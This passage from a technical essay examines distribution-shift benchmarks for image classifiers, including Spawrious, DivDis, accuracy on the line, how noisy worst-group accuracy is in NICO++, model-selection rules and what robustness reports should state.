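| IRM | 75.5% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 76.2% | 67.8% | 60.9% |
| CORAL | 89.7% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| CausIRL | 89.3% | 78.6% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 68.9% |

Every method scored 98 to 99% on new images with the training backgrounds. Scores under shift are much lower, but still far above the 0% that a model relying only on the background would get. This is probably due to pretraining, since ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds and a network trained on it already has features for telling them apart.

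The errors follow the backgrounds. The hard one-to-one test shows dachshunds in snow, and the ERM network's most common mistake is to label them as labradors, whose training pictures mostly show snow.

GroupDRO beat ERM by only 2.4 points on average. In the implementation used here, its groups are the two training environments, so it can't upweight particular pairs of breed and background. CORAL beat ERM by 7.3 points, and it isn't clear why. It matches features across environments, which should help most when the environments have different backgrounds. But it gained more on the medium many-to-many split (12.1 points), where both environments have the same four backgrounds in the same proportions, than on the hard one (9.3 points), where the backgrounds differ.

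The many-to-many task was harder for ERM on average, though its easy version was easier than any one-to-one version. Lynch and colleagues found most of the splits by random search and ranked their difficulty by how well ERM did, without a theory of what makes a split hard. A difference between the two tasks could therefore come from the structure of the correlation, the particular breeds and backgrounds, or both.

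### Learning several rules and choosing later

When several rules fit the training data equally well, a developer can train a network to find more than one of them and pick between them afterwards. DivDis, a method from 2022 whose name is short for "diversify and disambiguate", does this with unlabelled images from the conditions in which the model will be used. The network has several last layers, or heads, on top of shared features. Each head $f_h$ has to fit the labelled training data, and a penalty discourages the heads from making related predictions on the unlabelled images $x$:

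$$\sum_{h} \ell_{\text{train}}(f_h) + \lambda \sum_{h<k} I\left(f_h(x); f_k(x)\right).$$

The training set has 500 cows on grass and 500 camels on sand, and the unlabelled images are spread evenly over all four combinations of animal and background. If both heads use the background, their predictions on the unlabelled images are identical and have 1 bit of mutual information. If one uses the background and the other uses the animal, their predictions are independent and the penalty is zero. The penalty would also be zero if one head predicted "cow" for every unlabelled image, so a further term keeps the proportions of predicted classes plausible.

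The training data still can't determine which head is better. Choosing between them takes a few labels from outside the training set, preferably for images on which the heads disagree. For a cow on sand, one head predicts "camel" and the other "cow", so a single label would be enough if both heads followed their rules perfectly. Real heads make other errors too, so a handful of labels is safer. Someone could also inspect which parts of the image each head responds to.

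If the unlabelled images come from the same source as the training set, the two rules agree on every one of them and the penalty can't separate the heads. Unlabelled pictures with snow backgrounds may expose a disagreement, but a rule can be extended to a new background in many ways, and there is no guarantee that one of the heads has learned the right one. Lynch and colleagues list methods that train diverse models among those yet to be tried on Spawrious.

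### Separate shifts in separate attributes

Spawrious puts the correlation and the absent groups in the same attribute. Jeon and colleagues gave each shift an attribute of its own, which makes it possible to add shifts one at a time. They used five datasets in which every image has a label and three other recorded attributes. In dSprites, the label is a shape (square, ellipse or heart), and the other attributes are the object's colour, the background's colour and the object's size, with three values each. They created the shifts as follows:

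- Correlated attribute: squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue, apart from 1% of exceptions.
- Rare attribute value: red objects are much scarcer than yellow and blue ones.
- Unseen attribute value: no training image has a blue object.

Attributes without a shift stay evenly spread in the training data. A setting that combines shifts might tie colour to shape and also leave out purple backgrounds. The test set always contains every combination of attributes equally often. Assigning the shifts to attributes in every possible way gives 33 settings per dataset: 9 with one shift, 18 with two and 6 with all three. The study also includes three real-world datasets, bringing the total to 168 pairs of training and test data, 26 methods and more than 100,000 trained models.

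On average, accuracy fell as the number of shifts rose. Rare and unseen values together lowered accuracy more than either did alone. Spurious correlation lowered it even more than those two combined, and adding a rare or unseen value to the correlation made almost no further difference.

The two shifts together can reduce accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects, as a calculation for dSprites shows. A classifier that uses only the object's colour gets a third of the test images right, a loss of 67 percentage points. Another classifier recognises shapes perfectly but guesses on the unseen third of backgrounds, so it gets 78% right and loses 22 points. A classifier with both faults is right a third of the time on familiar backgrounds, because it uses colour, and a third of the time on unfamiliar ones, because it guesses. It therefore loses 67 points, while the separate losses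 add up to 89. When the correlation has already brought a model's accuracy close to chance, an unseen background can lower it little further.

Correlation also dominates partly because of the experimental settings. Only 1% of the training images break the correlation, which is about 11 of 1,091 in dSprites and two or three of 227 in CelebA. The correlation is therefore nearly perfect, and a weaker one might well do less harm than an unseen value. Training sets also differ in size. Shapes3D, another of the datasets, has 65 training images for the correlated attribute and 624 for the rare one, so Jeon and colleagues relied mainly on dSprites and CelebA to compare shifts.

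The study doesn't cover examples like the cows and camels, in which the same attribute both correlates with the class and takes a new value. In that example, a network that has learned to rely on the ground is tested on a kind of ground that wasn't in its training data. In dSprites, there is no particular reason for a new background to affect a network that relies on colour.

The next table shows the average performance of some of the methods across all settings, including those with a single shift. RandAugment and AutoAugment are fixed augmentations, and "pretrained" means pretrained on ImageNet.

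| | Five controlled datasets, from scratch | Pretrained | Three real-world datasets, from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| ViT, ordinary training | 49.6% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 70.9% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% | 51.9% | 68.3% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |
| GroupDRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
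| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

Pretraining added 19 points for ResNet-18 on the controlled datasets, about twice the gain from the best augmentation. Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentation works best overall on both kinds of data. On the real-world datasets, that is true only after pretraining, and even then an ordinary vision transformer did slightly better. Without pretraining, all four augmentation methods scored below a plain ResNet-18 on those datasets.

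Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that improves generalisation under one shift tends to improve it under the others, including shifts it wasn't designed for. This seems plausible for pretraining and augmentation, which can improve the features a network uses for everything.

### Accuracy on the line

Better features should also raise accuracy on ordinary test data, and on many benchmarks, models that do better on ordinary test data usually do better on shifted data too. Miller and colleagues named this pattern "accuracy on the line" in 2021. To look for it, researchers test many models on new examples from the training distribution (in-distribution accuracy) and on the shifted data. They then plot each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy under shift on the vertical axis, and check whether the points lie close to a rising line.

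Models with higher accuracy on the original distribution can also have higher accuracy under shift, even when every model does much worse under shift. On BREEDS, for example, the more accurate networks also tended to do better on withheld subclasses, but all of them still lost a lot of accuracy.

On the easy one-to-one split of Spawrious, the methods' ResNet-50 scores under shift range from 75% to 90%, although their in-distribution scores are all within about a point of each other. Plotted against in-distribution accuracy, the scores under shift would form a nearly vertical line, so in-distribution accuracy would be almost no help in choosing between the methods.

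Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that a harmful spurious correlation should break the line, because a model that relies on the correlation gains accuracy in distribution and loses it under shift. If the line holds, they conclude, the benchmark doesn't shift the correlation in a way that hurts accuracy, and so is "misspecified" for measuring robustness to it. This would also explain why ERM often performs best on such benchmarks.

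One paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states such a condition in words: the correlation must reverse in the shifted data, or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

The model of Pan and colleagues, used earlier for data collection, illustrates why a small change isn't enough. A classifier that ignores the background is right 92.1% of the time, whatever the background. A classifier fitted to data in which 90% of each class is on its usual background is right 96.7% of the time on usual backgrounds and 78.7% on exceptions.

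| Share of images on their usual background | Ignores the background | Uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| 80% | 92.1% | 93.1% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 87.7% |
| 10% | 92.1% | 80.5% |

When the usual share is 80%, the correlation is weaker than in training, and the second classifier has lost almost 2 points but is still ahead. On a benchmark with this shift, a classifier that relies on the background would therefore score higher. Using the background gains 4.6 points on usual images and loses 13.4 on exceptions, so it hurts overall only when the usual share falls below 13.4/(4.6 + 13.4), or about 74%.

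### What the audit found, and how it bears on absent groups

Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit drew on two suites, DomainBed and WILDS, and extended to text through the CivilComments dataset, where the team also found spurious correlations to be a concern. As an example of a harmful shift, the article describes a network that learns to detect collapsed lungs by looking for chest tubes. Doctors insert the tubes after the diagnosis, so the network will miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

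Salaudeen and colleagues recommend choosing benchmarks without accuracy on the line and looking for datasets in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed the correlations. They also warn against averaging results across datasets, because an average can hide the few where relying on a correlation hurts.

The diagnosis must account for which models are in the plot. Models with much better core features tend to be more accurate on both tests, which can produce a rising trend even when relying heavily on the background would be harmful. A more direct check would be to compare models whose core features are similarly good but which rely on the background to different degrees.

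For absent groups, the argument supports a narrower claim than the word "misspecified" suggests. A test on dog breeds withheld from training needn't reverse any correlation. If models with higher accuracy on the training breeds also did better on the withheld ones, a 30-point loss on the withheld breeds would still be real. The pattern would mean that general improvements help with new breeds and that the test is poor at detecting shortcuts. The Stanford article reports the team's conclusion that evaluating domain generalisation requires benchmarks without accuracy on the line. That goes too far if the goal is to measure performance on new hospitals or new breeds, where accuracy on the line can be a finding rather than a defect in the benchmark.

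A later paper with the same lead author, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports that a rising line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can be an artefact of averaging over a mixed test set. Its method, OODSelect, searches the shifted data for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. In widely used benchmarks, such subsets sometimes made up more than half of the shifted test data. A dataset can therefore show accuracy on the line and still contain a harmful correlation.

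In the table's 80% row, for example, the classifier that uses the background is 1 point ahead overall but 13.4 points behind on the exceptions.

Salaudeen found the subsets by training thousands of models and looking for shifted examples that the models that performed best in-distribution got wrong, according to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. The researchers set aside the examples misclassified most often, to avoid mistaking difficult images for evidence of a spurious correlation. Such a search can still turn up some subsets by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the images in a subset have something recognisable in common, which is part of the case for a real pattern.

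A subset on which accurate models fail might be a rare group, a missing combination or an unseen attribute value. OODSelect picks the subset using the models' errors, so finding out which of these it is requires comparing the subset with the training data.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Finding such failures takes labelled test data, which a developer often doesn't have for a new hospital or region. Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled images alone. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured how closely the ranking by each method's scores matched the ranking by true accuracy. Most methods did well on synthetic corruptions such as blur and noise, the usual test in earlier work, but generally failed on natural shifts.

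The natural shifts include both misleading correlations and absent groups. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, Yu and colleagues test only on the worst group, which is rare but present in training. For the domain generalisation datasets, they withhold whole domains, such as a drawing style or a camera location, which is closer to testing on an unseen attribute value. An overall failure on natural shifts therefore doesn't show which problem is harder.

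Difference of Confidences estimates a model's accuracy on new images by comparing its average confidence on them with its average confidence on validation images. The simplest version subtracts the drop in confidence from the validation accuracy. For the ResNet-50 that Su and colleagues tested on Living-17, accuracy on seen subtypes was 89.2%, and confidence fell from 93.4% on those subtypes to 84.4% on unseen ones. This gives an estimate of 80.2% for the unseen subtypes, but actual accuracy was 56.8%. Across their five datasets, the same calculation overestimates accuracy by 9 to 28 points. Such a method can therefore be badly wrong about absent subclasses even when no one has built in a spurious correlation.

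An estimate that is too high for every model could still rank the models correctly. That may be enough to choose between them, but not to decide whether any is safe to use.

Other methods have trouble with spurious correlation. One estimates accuracy from how often pairs of models agree, assuming that agreement on the original data and agreement on the shifted data are linearly related, as accuracy is. In Spawrious, two networks that both rely on the background would agree on nearly every test image while both being wrong. The method is not justified where the linear relationship for accuracy does not hold.

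Using one group as the whole test set can also change the mix of classes. The worst group in Waterbirds consists entirely of waterbirds, while about three quarters of the training images show landbirds. Confidence Optimal Transport measures how far the predicted classes on the test images are from the true class proportions in the validation set, and treats a small distance as a sign of high accuracy. If the validation set has the same proportions as training, the method would give a low estimate to a network that recognises every waterbird and a high estimate to one that labels three quarters of them as landbirds, which is only 25% accurate. It would fail because of the change in class proportions, even though the group is present in training, with 56 images.

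## How scoring and model selection affect the result

Even with labelled test data, the score depends on the number and size of the groups and on the data used to select the model. These factors matter most for groups absent from training, because these are often small and sometimes have no labels of their own.

### The lowest of many scores

Formal definitions of worst-group accuracy, such as the one in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, set no minimum group size, so a group of five images counts as much as a group of five thousand.

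Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 85% on each of $G$ groups, and each group has $n$ test images. The number of correct predictions in a group, $X$, then follows a binomial distribution. The lowest count is at least $k$ only if all $G$ counts are, so the expected lowest accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(X \geq k)^G.$$

With 360 groups, as in NICO++, this gives:

| Test images per group | Standard error for one group | Expected lowest accuracy |
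|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 points | 69% |
| 25 | 7 points | 61% |
| 10 | 11 points | 46% |
| 5 | 16 points | 28% |

No group is harder than any other here, so the whole shortfall from 85% is due to chance. Waterbirds hardly has this problem because it has only four groups, and the smaller ones have 642 test images each. Four groups of that size would have an expected minimum of about 83.5%.

If group sizes differ, the smallest groups have a large influence on the lowest group accuracy, because their measured accuracy varies more by chance. A model with a true accuracy of 85% scores 50% or less on about 1 in 100 random samples of 10 images, but on fewer than 1 in 100 million samples of 50 images.

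### The smallest groups in NICO++

Yang and colleagues withheld a pair of class and context in NICO++ from training when it had too few images, so the groups absent from training are also the smallest test groups. Mahajan and colleagues report that 337 of the 360 pairs occur in training, which leaves 23 absent.

If every other pair has its full 50 test images, the 23 absent pairs share the remaining 633, an average of about 28 each. Judging by the published scores, a few of these pairs seem to have far fewer.

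In the results without attribute labels, Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 25.0 ± 0.0 for reweighting and 33.3 ± 0.0 for ReWeightCRT. A group of 50 images can't produce either score, because its accuracy can only be a multiple of 2%. A score of 25.0% requires a group size divisible by 4, and 33.3% requires one divisible by 3.

The other scores fit the same explanation. If every run scored 25, 30, 33.3 or 40%, and the ± figures are standard errors over three runs (Yang and colleagues call them standard deviations), then combinations of three such scores reproduce the published figures for 15 of the 17 methods. The table shows some of these combinations.

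| Method | Published score on NICO++ | Three runs that reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 25, 40, 40 |
| JTT | 30.6 ± 2.3 | 25, 33.3, 33.3 |
| GroupDRO | 31.1 ± 0.9 | 30, 30, 33.3 |
| Reweighting | 25.0 ± 0.0 | 25, 25, 25 |
| ReWeightCRT | 33.3 ± 0.0 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |

Two test groups, one with 10 images and one with 12, would be enough to produce all four values if the model got 3 or 4 images right in each. This is an inference from the scores, because the paper gives only the total size of the test set. Counting the images in each pair with the released code and data would show whether it is correct.

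If the inference is right, the 8-point difference between reweighting and ReWeightCRT could come from a single photograph. The zeros after the ± sign don't show that the scores are precise, because they measure variation across random training seeds, and the test images are the same for every seed. With 4 correct answers out of 12, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 14% to 61%.

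The results with attribute labels show that worst-group accuracy can be erratic. CRT and ReWeightCRT both retrain the last layer, CRT with balanced sampling and ReWeightCRT with reweighting. Their average accuracies on NICO++ were 85.2% and 85.0%, but their worst-group accuracies were 43.3% and 23.3%.

The worst pairs in NICO++ are probably hard to classify as well as small, because chance alone would rarely produce such low scores. A network with a true accuracy of 85% on a group of 10 images would get 4 or fewer right only about once in 700 draws.

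### Getting a steadier minimum

One remedy is to use fewer groups. *FACTS* (2023), a paper on finding biases in image classifiers, merges the classes of NICO++ into broader ones and draws 50 test images for each pair of broad class and context, giving 36 groups and 1,800 test images. If true accuracy is 85% in every group, the expected lowest measured accuracy is about 74%, compared with 69% for 360 groups. However, with broader classes, a network's failure on one of the original classes could go undetected.

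Another option is to use more test data. Koh and colleagues tripled the test set for the CivilComments dataset in WILDS to measure worst-group accuracy more reliably. This cuts the standard error by a factor of about 1.7 if the groups grow in proportion. They also dropped one group, comments that mention psychiatric or mental illness, because it had too few examples. Baseline accuracy had seemed higher on that group than on the others, so they thought dropping it was unlikely to affect worst-group accuracy.

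Pooling the absent groups would give a far better estimate of how networks handle missing combinations than the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group. The 23 pairs withheld from NICO++ have about 630 test images in total, so their combined accuracy would have a standard error of less than 2 percentage points. Reports should also include an average that weights each pair equally, because the larger pairs would dominate the combined accuracy.

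### When a group is a whole class

Living-17 has no attribute labels, so its worst-group accuracy is its worst-class accuracy, which can hide a failure on one subclass. If a class scores 60%, the worse of its two test subclasses could have scored anywhere from 20% to 60%.

The class with the lowest score may not contain the worst subclass. If a network gets 95% of one breed of dog right, 5% of another breed, and 45% of each of two kinds of bear, then dogs score 50% and bears score 45%. The worst-class score is therefore the 45% for bears, which doesn't reflect the 5% on the second breed of dog.

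Scoring by subclass would show this failure, but it would also split the 17 classes of 100 images into 34 subclasses of 50. Chance would then affect the minimum more, though still much less than in NICO++.

### Absent from training but present in validation

The validation set of NICO++ includes the pairs withheld from training, so Mahajan and colleagues decline to call the dataset a test of compositional shift. By the same arithmetic, the 23 withheld pairs have about 300 validation images (roughly 13 each), which is 3.4% of the validation set.

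The effect of including the withheld pairs in the validation set depends on how a method uses that set. DFR trains on it, but most methods use it only to choose a model. If developers choose by average accuracy, the withheld pairs will seldom change the choice, because they make up only 3.4% of the images. If developers choose by worst-group accuracy, the choice may often depend on the withheld pairs, because they are the smallest groups and possibly the hardest. However, worst-group accuracy is very noisy when it is computed from groups of 13 images.

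Recent work still puts unseen groups in the validation set. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses only the foxes and wolves from NICO++. The training images show both animals in four contexts (grass, outdoor, rock and water). Images from the other two contexts, autumn and dim, are split at random into 15% for validation and 85% for testing. The four test groups have between 113 and 200 images, so the minimum is much steadier than in the SubpopBench version. But all 115 validation images come from the two withheld contexts, so using them to choose a model selects the one that does best on those contexts.

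Su and colleagues use a stricter design and, apart from one diagnostic experiment, keep the unseen subtypes for the final test.

Both designs are legitimate. Using the validation images from the fox and wolf dataset measures how well a method does when a developer has a few labelled examples of the new context, while the stricter design measures how well it does when nobody anticipated that context. Scores under the stricter design will usually be lower, so comparing scores across the two designs would make a method look worse just because its test was stricter.

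### The rule for choosing a model

A training run produces many versions of a network, and a search over settings multiplies them. Yang and colleagues' project page defines three rules for picking one:

- the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set, which they call an oracle because a developer couldn't use it in practice
- the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires attribute labels there
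- the highest worst-class accuracy on the validation set, which requires only class labels

They also tested other rules that need no attribute labels. The table gives the loss in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the oracle. The MIMICNotes task is to use the first 48 hours of a patient's hospital notes to predict whether the patient will die.

| Rule on the validation set | All 12 datasets | CheXpert | MIMICNotes | NICO++ | Living-17 | ImageNetBG |
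|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 3.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 10.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Lowest calibration error | 17.9 | 20.3 | 16.2 | 20.0 | 28.8 | 16.9 |

Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy loses only 2.4 points on average, while choosing by overall accuracy loses 10.2. This difference of nearly 8 points comes from model selection alone and is larger than many published gains from new training methods. Calibration error is the worst selection rule, probably because a barely trained network that guesses with low confidence can be well calibrated.

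Selecting models by worst-class accuracy helps mainly on the nine datasets without absent groups. On those, selecting by overall accuracy instead lowers the score by about 10 points. On NICO++, Living-17 and ImageNetBG, it lowers the score by less than 2 points on average. The classes in Living-17 and ImageNetBG are equally large, so a network can't get high overall accuracy there while doing poorly on a rare class, which makes the two selection rules more alike.

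The losses on NICO++ also depend on chance, because the oracle selects the highest of many worst-group accuracies measured on the same test images. If the worst group has about a dozen images, part of the oracle's 5.3-point advantage may come from one image classified correctly by chance.

Papers that reuse SubpopBench don't always select models by the same rule. Yang and colleagues use oracle selection in their tables with attribute labels. Bell and colleagues also had group labels at every stage, but chose models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. A developer could achieve a score obtained this way, whereas an oracle-selected score is an upper limit.

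Model selection can't explain every difference between the published tables. ERM's worst-group accuracy with oracle selection is 18.7% on MIMICNotes and 0.0% on CXRMultisite, but the summary table without attribute labels lists 80.4% and 50.1%. ERM doesn't use attribute labels in training, and oracle selection should not do so much worse than selection without the test set. The two tables must differ in the measure or in some other setting, so their scores for these datasets aren't comparable.

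### Absent from which training?

Yang and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet for every image benchmark except Living-17, and Bell and colleagues used them for all of their image benchmarks. A group absent from the last stage of training may therefore have appeared during pretraining.

One can at least check ImageNet's labels, as Su and colleagues did for their pretraining control. This doesn't fully prove that a group is absent, because a photograph labelled as one thing may show another in the background.

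Proving that a group is absent is much harder for collections from the web. LAION-2B, one of the pretraining sets in Yang and colleagues' comparison, has 2.32 billion captioned pictures. If someone checked a random million of them and found no bicycles in water, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would, by a standard rule, be about 3 in a million, so the full collection could still contain up to about 7,000 such pictures.

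Searching all the captions would cover the whole collection, but it would miss a picture of a half-submerged bicycle captioned "our summer holiday". An image-recognition network might find that picture, but the network may be poor at recognising rare combinations. Both methods also require access to the data, and OpenAI has not released the 400 million image-caption pairs it used to train CLIP.

At this scale, anything that people commonly photograph is also unlikely to be absent. If one web picture in 100 million shows a given combination, a random collection the size of LAION-2B would contain about 23 examples. For models trained on such collections, "rare in pretraining, absent from fine-tuning" is usually a safer description than "unseen". A tester who needs a group that is certain to be absent can train from scratch, as with Living-17, or use images made after the pretraining data were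 collected. The second option works only if the images show a new kind of thing, because the pretraining data probably already include older photographs of a familiar subject such as a papillon.

### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Worst-group accuracy measures how many members of a group the network classifies correctly. It doesn't directly measure how many of the network's predictions of a class are right, which is called precision:

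$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false positives}}.$$

Yang and colleagues measured worst-class precision, which is the lowest precision for any class. They found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision, and called this a fundamental trade-off. Their detailed results show the trade-off clearly on two datasets but not on Waterbirds. AUROC, in the last column, is the probability that a random member of one class gets a higher score for that class than a random member of the other.

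| Dataset and method | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-class precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ERM | 62.6% | 76.4% | 98.4% |
| CelebA, DFR | 90.4% | 63.2% | 97.9% |
| MIMICNotes, ERM | 18.7% | 63.1% | 85.3% |
| MIMICNotes, GroupDRO | 72.6% | 25.7% | 85.0% |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 69.1% | 60.7% | 91.0% |
| Waterbirds, DFR | 91.0% | 77.5% | 97.4% |

Round numbers close to the MIMICNotes results illustrate the trade-off. Of 1,000 patients, 100 die. One classifier predicts death for 30 patients and is right about 20 of them, so it finds 20% of the deaths with a precision of 67%. Another predicts death for 290 patients and is right about 75, so it finds 75% of the deaths with a precision of 26%. The second classifier finds 55 more deaths but also raises 205 more false alarms, and its overall accuracy is 76% rather than 91%. Whether it is better depends on what the hospital does with an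 alarm.

The AUROC column may show why Waterbirds is different. On MIMICNotes and CelebA, AUROC barely changes, so the group-robust network ranks examples about as well as the ERM network and mainly predicts the rarer class more readily. Changing the ERM network's decision threshold might give much the same result. On Waterbirds, AUROC rises by more than 6 points, which means DFR separates the two kinds of bird better, so worst-group accuracy and precision can both improve. Calling the trade-off "fundamental" is therefore too strong, because it holds for a fixed ranking of the examples, but a better ranking can improve both measures.

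Calibration follows a similar pattern. GroupDRO raised expected calibration error from 3.3 to 8.0 points on CelebA and from 2.1 to 22.2 on MIMICNotes, but lowered it from 12.9 to 9.1 on Waterbirds.

### What to state so that readers can tell the shifts apart

Datasets with the same name can test different shifts. In Yang and colleagues' version of MetaShift, every group has at least 196 training images. The 2026 paper with the foxes and wolves also uses a dataset called MetaShift, but with different groups. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* lists the number of images in every group, including groups with none, so readers can work out which shift each of its datasets tests.

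| | Cats and dogs (MetaShift) | Foxes and wolves (NICO++) |
|---|---|---|
| Training contexts | Sofa and bed for cats; bench and bike for dogs | The same four for both animals |
| Best training accuracy from the context alone | 100% | 63%, against 55% for always answering "wolf" |
| Test contexts | Shelf | Autumn and dim |
| Validation and test images, all from withheld contexts | 81 and 460 | 115 and 649 |

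In both datasets, every test context is an unseen attribute value. But in the cats and dogs dataset, context also correlates perfectly with class in training. If a network fails on a cat on a shelf, it may have learned to recognise sofas instead of cats, or it may recognise cats but not when they are on shelves. For the foxes and wolves, the first explanation is much less likely.

A report on either kind of shift should therefore give:

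- the number of training, validation and test images in each group, with zeros shown, and whether each absent group is a missing combination or has an unseen attribute value
- separate scores for common, rare and absent groups, with confidence intervals
- the rule for choosing the model, and whether it used any images from the absent groups
- the pretraining data, and what anyone did to check them for those groups
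- precision for each class, especially if one class is rare

Counts and scores show which shifts are present, but not how much of a failure each one causes. Measuring each shift's effect requires three training sets of the same size: one with the misleading correlation, one with the same groups in balanced proportions, and one that also includes the absent group. If accuracy on camels in snow is 40% after training on the first set, 60% on the second and 90% on the third, then removing the correlation between animal and background accounts for 20 points of the improvement, and adding pictures of snow accounts for the other 30.
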